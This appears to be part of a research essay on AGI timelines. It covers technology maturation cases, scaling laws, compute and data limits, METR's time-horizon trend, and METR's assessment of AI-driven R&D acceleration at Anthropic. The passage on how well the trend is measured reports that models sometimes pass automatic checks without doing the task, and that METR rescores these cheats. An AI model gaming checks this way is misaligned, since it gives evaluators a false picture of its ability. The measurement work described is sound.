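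The commenter also proposed checking how many of the jumps AI Impacts studied had surprised experts at the time. The researchers chose those cases because progress seemed to depart from the earlier trend, which is less biased than choosing them because an expert had said something foolish.

The objection applies less to the forecasts for solar power and mathematics, because they come from whole panels and published series instead of single remarks. All 2,905 projections of solar costs were too cautious, so nobody selected only the bad ones. But people write about solar power because its forecasts failed so badly. A fair estimate of how often experts are too pessimistic would also have to include the International Energy Agency's accurate projections of energy demand and the over-optimistic forecasts of American nuclear costs.

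### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

The table compares the main cases and adds controlled fusion because many of the same people began work on both fusion and fission. The second column gives the time from the first working demonstration to 20% of peak use where figures exist, and otherwise to reliable routine use. The third shows whether people knew the goal was possible when the period of fastest progress began.

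| Case | Proof of concept to maturity | Known to be feasible? | Did money buy progress? | Was success cheap to measure? | Cost of a failure | New infrastructure or approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | About 35 years for electricity | No | Yes | Yes, in small piles | Low in early tests, high in a power station | Yes |
| DNA sequencing | About 38 years | Yes | Yes | Yes, in letters read | Low | Little for research, much for medicine |
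| Solar power | About 65 years | Yes | Yes, through subsidies | Yes, in cost per watt | Low | Grid connections |
| Protein structures | 2 to 4 years | Doubtful | Partly | Yes, by blind contest | Low | No |
| AI in mathematics | Too early to say | No | Yes | Yes, by answer keys and Lean | Low | No |
| Driverless cars | Over 20 years so far | Only on easy roads | Partly | No | Injury or death | Maps and permits |
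| Controlled fusion | Not mature | Not for a power station | Partly | No | Years of work | Yes |

Only protein structure prediction matured quickly by this measure. The other cases were fast during one stage. Fission went from discovery to a working reactor in four years, but nuclear electricity took decades to spread. The costs of sequencing and solar power fell over long periods, and neither technology was new by the time people found it surprising. This is why nuclear and solar power can be standard examples of speed yet be slower than the median in Gross and colleagues' sample.

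If a case counts as fast when it had a stage of unusually rapid progress, only driverless cars and fusion are slow. They differ from the fast cases most clearly in how hard it is to measure progress. Fermi's group built about 20 test piles between July and December 1942, and a laboratory can now check thousands of mathematical proofs in a day. Fusion researchers may wait years for the next machine, and a car company needs hundreds of millions of miles of driving to measure how often its cars kill people.

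The amount of harm a failure does divides the cases in nearly the same way, so the two factors are hard to separate. Engineers can't let cars crash thousands of times to find out what goes wrong, whereas a wrong answer in mathematics does almost no harm.

In the fast cases, money funded more attempts at something that people could already measure. Money alone isn't enough, since companies and governments have spent billions on driverless cars and fusion, and both have been slow. Knowing that the goal is possible doesn't explain the difference either. Fission matured quickly, although nobody knew that a chain reaction would work when physicists discovered it, while fusion has been slow even though physicists knew from the sun that it releases energy.

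Once a technology works, infrastructure and approval seem to matter most to how quickly it matures. Biologists could use AlphaFold on the day they downloaded it, but a new reactor needs a site, a licence and years of construction. The larger samples are consistent with this. Products that replaced an older one took a median of 27 years to mature, compared with 35.5 for those that needed a new market. Bento and Wilson also found shorter early phases for technologies that fitted into existing systems, such as wind turbines on an electricity grid. The size of each unit and its initial cost made no clear difference. However, their study covered only 16 technologies, which they sorted by their own judgement.

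Seven cases are too few to prove any of this. A factor unrelated to speed that applies to two of the seven would match exactly the two slow ones by chance one time in 21. With five such independent factors, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 22%. The real risk of a false pattern is higher, because whoever chooses and scores the factors already knows which cases were slow. Cheap measurement is still the most believable explanation, because there is an obvious reason it would help.

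### Language models on the same scale

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, collects the user numbers OpenAI has published since then.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| October 2024 | 250 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion |
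| Autumn 2026 | 1.2 billion |

If ChatGPT's use had peaked at 1.2 billion weekly users, 20% of that peak would be 240 million, which it passed within two years of its launch. The video recorder, the fastest consumer product in Gross and colleagues' sample, took eight years from first sale to reach 20% of its peak. ChatGPT is still growing, so the date it reached 20% of its eventual peak will probably turn out to be later. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, OpenAI claims to have added 200 million weekly users in two months. But even if ChatGPT eventually reaches 5 billion weekly users, it passed a fifth of that in August 2026, less than four years after its launch.

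How long language models took to get from invention to wide use depends on what counts as the first prototype. OpenAI built its first GPT model in 2018, six years before ChatGPT passed 240 million users. Researchers had published a language model based on a neural network by 2003, and counting from then gives 21 years, about as long as flat-screen televisions took.

ChatGPT could spread quickly because people already had phones and computers and could try it for free. Only about 8% of weekly users pay for it, or more than 100 million customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Most paying users were individuals in February 2026, when OpenAI counted more than 50 million individual subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. These figures count people rather than firms, and a firm can buy subscriptions without changing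 much about how it works.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have it. That is consistent with routine use, although the data are OpenAI's own and don't show how reliable the answers are.

Bento and Wilson (2014), in *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies*, point out that technologies with a wider impact tend to spread more slowly. Wind power took two decades to grow, but steam engines took a century to have a strong effect on the economy. ChatGPT's growth suggests that a future AGI could reach many users soon after its release, but it is weak evidence about when anyone will build one.

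### How AI research scores

AI research shares some features with the fast cases and some with the slow ones.

Human brains show that general intelligence is possible, so in one sense AGI is known to be feasible. The sun similarly showed that fusion was possible, but not that engineers could achieve it with the methods they had. Nobody has shown that today's methods for training AI are enough for AGI.

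So far, AI developers have often been able to build better models by spending more money, mostly on computing power and experiments, without waiting for a new idea. In that respect AI resembles sequencing in the late 1990s.

How easily success can be measured depends on the task. Mathematics and code are easy to check, but a manager's or policy analyst's advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and other events will affect the outcome. AI developers can follow many test scores, but they have no equivalent of Fermi's *k*, a single number with a known value at which the technology would work.

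A model's mistakes do little harm until it takes actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can buy things online, but Mediasat reports that the user has to confirm every payment. This limits the damage from a mistake, but it also means the agent can't do the whole job alone.

AI needs huge data centres and a lot of electricity, but its users need little that they don't already have. A company can give an AI system to its programmers in a day. Doctors, drug developers and others who work under strict rules will often need approval first, but this affects when AI is used more than when it becomes capable.

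On these factors, AI for programming and mathematics looks like protein prediction, and AI for work that is slow to judge or dangerous to get wrong looks more like driverless cars. AGI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so rapid progress on the first kind of work is not enough. But AI that writes good code can help researchers build better AI, which could speed up progress on the second kind too. Solar panels could not help design better solar panels, so the older cases give little idea of how much difference this will make.

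## Compute, data and the pace of AI progress

In 2019 OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs. Four years later GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on college entrance exams. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the biggest reason was that OpenAI applied far more computation to much the same method. A forecast that extends this progress depends on how much extra computation improves the models and how long computation can keep growing.

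### How error falls with scale

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Researchers call its average prediction error the loss. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that the loss *L* closely followed a formula:

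L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the estimated error that no model could remove, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Formulas of this kind are called scaling laws. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, is about 6 × *N* × *D*.

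The group's best-known model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size and that much data, the formula gives a loss 0.247 above the minimum, of which 0.084 comes from the model's limited size and 0.163 from the limited data. A model ten times as large, trained on the same data, would still be 0.201 above the minimum. With ten times the data as well, the excess would fall to 0.124. So it takes about 100 times the compute to halve the excess loss, and most of the gain disappears if the data can't grow too.

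When developers divide compute optimally between model size and data, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining excess error. If compute grows fivefold every year, the excess error falls by about 22% a year. If developers instead added the same amount of compute each year, the second 30% cut would take ten times as long as the first, and the third ten times as long as the second. Wright's law has the same form, with cumulative production in place of compute, so solar panels also needed exponential growth in production for their cost to fall steadily.

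A lower loss matters only if it makes models more capable. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI found a predictable relationship between training compute and success on a set of coding problems. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 forum post, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. A small gain in a test score may be a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The scaling law predicts the loss well, but not how low the loss must be for a model to do a scientist's job.

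### How fast the inputs have grown

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. 80,000 Hours, using mostly Epoch's figures, gives a rate of a little over fourfold a year for a longer period and breaks the growth down.

| What grew | Factor per year |
|---|---|
| Spending on training | 2.5 |
| Processing power of chips | 1.3 |
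| Adaptation of chips to AI work | 1.3 |
| Training compute (the product of the rows above) | 4.2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 |
| Effective compute (training compute × algorithmic efficiency) | about 12 |

Counted in doublings, spending explains nearly two thirds of the growth in training compute. Better chips explain the rest.

Algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less compute a later method needs for the same result, is the least certain figure. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. At those rates, efficiency improves by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Compute itself is growing four or five times a year, so effective compute, the product of the two, could be growing about 7 to 26 times a year.

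In its guide, 80,000 Hours projects that by around 2028 a developer could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. More compute would contribute a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms would contribute the rest. But elsewhere in the guide, 80,000 Hours expects only "over 100x" GPT-4's compute by 2028, which would bring the total closer to 30,000 times GPT-4's effective compute.

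Part of the past growth also can't be repeated. The total computing power available for AI has grown only about threefold a year. Training runs grew faster because companies gave them a larger share of the total, and that share can't exceed 100%.

### Running out of text

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for training models on good text several times. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

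A rough calculation gives a similar date. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the stock. Under DeepMind's scaling law, data should grow roughly as the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, data should grow about 2.2-fold. At that rate a twentyfold increase would take 3.7 years, so the text would run out around 2028. Even a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last only a year and a half longer.

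Reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in mathematics, has made this limit less important, because it needs problems with checkable answers rather than more text. Developers can also use a model's correct solutions to train the next model, which can then solve harder problems and produce more solutions. 80,000 Hours argues that this isn't circular, because the answers are checked by something outside the model. It also argues that these solutions are better training material than most of the web, because they include the whole chain of reasoning.

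The method works best where a program can check the work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. There is some evidence that the method helps elsewhere too. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved at legal reasoning although OpenAI does not seem to have trained it specifically for that. AI models can also grade answers to questions that have no single correct solution, but then the quality of the training depends on the quality of the grader.

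In 2024, reinforcement learning also used a tiny fraction of training compute, so developers could scale it up much faster than their total compute budgets. Suppose its share rose from 1% to 50% in two years while total training compute grew fourfold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning would then have grown 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning now takes up most of training compute, so from here it can grow only about as fast as the total.

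### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the trend that people most often extrapolate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure it uses, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

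METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects over a hundred tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

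A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success is about even across such tasks as a whole, but it varies widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January, METR (2026) revised its tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. METR later found an error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably slightly too short. 80,000 Hours puts the recent doubling time at four months.

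### From 16 hours to a working month

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models could manage tasks of about three hours at an 80% success rate by September 2026. Going from three-hour tasks to month-long tasks takes 5.8 doublings. METR has found similar growth rates at both success rates, so the same doubling times apply.

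| Doubling time | From 16 hours, at 50% success | From 3 hours, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 17 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 37 months |

Counting from May 2026, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks between March 2027 and early 2028. Counting from September 2026, they would reach 80% between early 2028 and late 2029. Requiring 80% instead of 50% therefore delays the date by one to two years, about as much as the choice of doubling time changes it.

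Horizons of 16 and 3 hours also determine the shape of the S-curve, which implies that the same model would complete about one in eight month-long tasks but would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The four-minute horizon may matter more than the 16-hour one for work where mistakes are costly, although nobody has measured either end of this curve well.

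### How well the trend is measured

METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A test can't distinguish between two models that both pass nearly all of it, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI tests often reach this point within two years of release.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows both how fast AI is progressing and how uncertain the estimates are. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model before it, and she concluded that her forecast was much too cautious. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of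 3.6 doublings, which is slightly more than the gap between 16 hours and a month.

Results near the ceiling also depend on how METR scores cheating. Models sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the task, so METR uses software and human reviewers to find these cases and rescores them. If a model passes half of the 16-hour tasks but a fifth of those passes are cheats, its true success rate is 40%. If rescoring lowers the rest of the curve to match, the model's horizon drops from 16 hours to about 10.

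The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, an error that large would move every date by about five months. The blogger couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the growth rate itself.

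Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed much of the easier range in 2024, so a doubling time fitted to the years since then probably overstates how fast they will progress on longer tasks.

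METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

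### Test tasks and real research

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of earlier work. The times in the chart are therefore closer to what a new employee or freelancer would need than someone familiar with the project. Real jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the quality of the whole result than when a program ran a check.

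AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The technology writer Ramez Naam had read OpenAI's earlier figures, which ended in July, as flat. The October figures clearly rise at these lengths, but Naam still argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they count against METR's trend. He calculates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google's. Estimates in the style of METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that the gap between the two estimates for OpenAI widened between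 June and October.

A rough check on OpenAI's figures takes the middle of each band (2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale) and fits METR's kind of S-curve to the two results for each month. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on just two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the bands. On this calculation, OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones, so progress looks fast at a 50% success rate and nearly flat at 80%.

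If real research were 33 times as hard as the test, but reliability on both grew at the same rate, the gap would be five doublings, which would delay the dates in the earlier table by 15 to 33 months. If reliability grows more slowly on real work than on the test, as Naam believes, the delay will get longer over time.

AI performance also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. It has found similar growth rates in other fields, which suggests that AI is improving in many of them even though it lags behind its performance in software. However, most of METR's tests in those fields also have answers that are easy to score.

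### Limits around 2030

80,000 Hours expects the compute available for training to at least triple each year until 2028. After that, it expects several obstacles to slow this growth.

Money is the easiest limit on scaling to measure. Companies can afford training runs that cost about $10 billion, but scaling up another hundredfold after 2028 would require trillions of dollars of investment. AI revenue would have to cover much of that. Revenue from leading AI models is about $100 billion a year and has at least tripled every year. If it kept tripling annually, it would reach $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of today's world economy, in just over four years. Investors are likely to keep investing only while revenue grows.

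Chips may be a harder limit. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes all the leading AI chips, and they already take up about half of its most advanced production. Once they take up nearly all of it, their output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories depend on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that ASML could support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow by a little over 50% a year. A hundredfold increase would then take more than ten years, compared with about three at the recent rate.

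Electricity could also run short. If AI chips keep selling at the current rate, they will use about 4% of American electricity by 2028, though estimates differ by a factor of two. A tenfold increase in their electricity use would bring that to 40% or more. Companies could afford to pay two or three times the usual price, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, but they would still have to wait for new power stations. In 2024, Epoch's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that by 2030 developers could carry out a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, with electricity and chips as the tightest limits.

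Better algorithms depend on researchers, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, although not all of them do research. No industry can multiply its staff by ten every four years for long. Slower growth in compute would also slow progress in algorithms, since researchers need compute for experiments.

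These limits slow progress but do not stop it. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it increases 144-fold in two years. If compute grows only 50% a year while algorithms still improve threefold a year, the same increase takes 3.3 years. If algorithmic improvement also slows to 1.7-fold a year, it takes 5.3 years.

### AGI soon, or much later?

80,000 Hours argues that the chance of AGI arriving differs from one five-year period to the next, though many people assume it stays about the same. If AI improves mainly because its inputs grow, the chance of reaching AGI in a given year depends on how much they grow that year. In that case, AGI is most likely to arrive while inputs are growing fast, and if it hasn't arrived by about 2030, the wait could be long.

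Suppose AGI needs between 1 and a trillion times today's effective compute, and the multiple is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale. The range spans 12 powers of ten. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, developers cover slightly more than one power of ten each year, so the chance of reaching AGI is about 9% a year. If growth falls to 2.5-fold, as it would with the slower growth in compute and algorithms described above, the chance falls to about 3% a year.

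The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. A range of six powers of ten would double both percentages, and nobody knows which range is right. If today's methods can't produce AGI at any scale, the calculation doesn't apply. AGI would then require a new idea, and although compute helps researchers test ideas, it may not help them find the right one sooner. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously. The strongest case it gives against AGI by 2030 is that AI will master well-defined tasks but remain poor at long, vague ones that are hard to check. Companies would eventually automate all the easily checked work, and revenue would stop growing, followed by investment.

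AI could also loosen the limits by doing part of the research itself. METR investigated Anthropic and concluded that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, although training compute had not grown any faster (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, The Indian Express, 2026). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of it.

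### Toby Ord's case for a slowdown

Toby Ord, who used the stories of flight and fission in *The Precipice*, expects AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027, before chips and electricity run short. His essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) examines OpenAI's published charts for o1. A model can improve through more reinforcement learning or by thinking for longer about each question. Ord found that reinforcement learning needed twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, so matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

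Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget. By mid-2025, Ord noted, xAI was spending about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the rest of the model's training. Another tenfold increase would then multiply the cost of the whole training run by more than five. Longer thinking is also expensive, because a company pays for it every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. By October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September.

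People who expect AGI soon accept part of this. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, horizons grew about tenfold a year after 2024, up from threefold before, and growth is likely to slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute. If growth returned to threefold a year, the horizon would double about every 230 days, and lengthening it from 16 hours to a month would take about 26 months.

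80,000 Hours replies that researchers have found a new source of improvement every year or two, usually when an old one began to run out. Reinforcement learning took off in 2024 while commentators were saying that progress had stalled. Older methods can also start producing gains again. Claude Mythos scored well above the trend on a group of tests, and the leading explanation is that Anthropic gave it a much larger first stage of training on text. The cost of a given result also keeps falling, so one that only a large company can afford this year may be cheap in two years.

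The results of 2026 don't settle whether AI progress will slow. AI advanced quickly that year, most clearly in mathematics and programming, but Ord did not expect a slowdown until 2027. His argument is also about cost, so a higher score counts against it only if developers achieved it without spending many times more.

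## What forecasters conclude about the arrival of AGI

AGI forecasts current in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI, but much of it comes from disagreement about whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. A useful starting point is an estimate based only on the history of other research fields.

### What history alone suggests

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, Davidson (2021) asked what chance of AGI someone should expect if they knew little more than how long researchers had been trying to build it. His summary, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He counts the years of research from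 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method as a series of trials, each of which succeeds or fails. In the simplest version each year is one trial. Nobody knows the true chance of success per year, so each failure is also a sign that the chance is low. If *p* is the chance assumed for the first year, the estimate for the next year after *n* failures is 1/(1/*p* + *n*). With a *p* of 1/300, it falls to 1/370 after 70 years. Multiplying the chances of failure for *m* further years and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

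m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

For the ten years after 2026, *n* is 70 and *m* is 10. The table shows how much depends on *p*.

| Chance assumed for the first year | Success within 50 years of starting | AGI in the ten years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 2.6% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 5.6% |

Davidson preferred a *p* of 1/300 and considered anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. He compared AGI with several kinds of past achievement. When a serious scientific field openly sets out to build an ambitious technology, it succeeds fairly often within a few decades, which suggests that *p* is not very small. Inventions that transformed the whole nature of work have been very rare, which suggests a smaller *p*. He also used the time mathematicians took to settle famous conjectures. All of this involves judgement, and the first comparison has a selection effect, because people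 remember the fields that succeeded.

The starting date affects the estimate much less than *p* does. With a *p* of 1/300, assuming that serious work on AGI began in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the estimate only from 2.6% to 3%.

Davidson also counted trials in researcher-years and in compute. If progress depends on the amount of research or computing power, years when these grow quickly should count for more than years when they barely change. Suppose each doubling of the compute in the largest training runs is one trial, again with a *p* of 1/300. Compute has doubled roughly once a year on average since the 1950s, so the past still contains about 70 failures. But it now grows about fivefold a year, which is 2.3 doublings, so the next ten years would contain 23 trials, and the chance of AGI in that time rises to 5.9%. If growth drops to 50% a year after 2030, as it could because of limits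 on chip production, the same ten years contain about 13 trials and the chance is 3.4%.

Combining several versions of the method, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, and found that other plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking* called the method "useless", because no clear-cut event counts as the first trial and nobody can sensibly give it a probability. That is a fair criticism of any exact figure, but the method is more useful as a check on extreme claims. Someone who puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 50%, or at one in a million, needs strong evidence to move that far from 3 or 6%.

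### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

The main new evidence is that AI now helps researchers build better AI, which could then help them more. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on a threshold, as in Fermi's reactor. Suppose AI takes 12 months to double in ability, and the improved AI helps enough that each doubling takes 20% less time than the last. The next two doublings take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and in theory an unlimited number fit into five years. But research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. If that effect outweighs AI's help and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, progress slows down.

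From August to October 2026, staff of METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon chart, studied internal data at Anthropic to measure how much the company's own models were speeding up its work. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

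METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part at the end of 2025. It found no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

METR also listed reasons the estimate might be too high, Infobae reports. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 25% higher than the measured rate, the factor of 1.9 falls to 1.5. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

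Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. One sceptic of rapid acceleration wrote that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details could help other companies speed up too. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

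Anthropic's own published estimates had been lower than METR's. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later report on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models.

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, to meet it, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In a stock-market filing that November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study,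 thinks Anthropic had already met it. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate, while METR compared it with a period that may have been slow.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August risk report that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

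### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra reasons that doubling the overall pace of progress takes far more than doubling each researcher's speed. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms, and AI assistance mainly speeds up improvement in the algorithms. If algorithms normally contribute half of progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they contribute two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough.

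Researchers also need compute to run experiments. In a simple economic model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour. Cotra settles on algorithms improving two to three times as fast, which in this model takes four to nine times as much labour. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain it. She ends up with researchers working about ten times as fast, though she thinks a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

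In informal polls on the company's messaging system, Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain on a task doesn't translate into a gain for the whole company.

Kwa (2026), also of METR, used a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He notes that others at METR disagree. If AI writes longer code than people do for the same job, the real gain is smaller.

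### How AI Futures arrived at 2027

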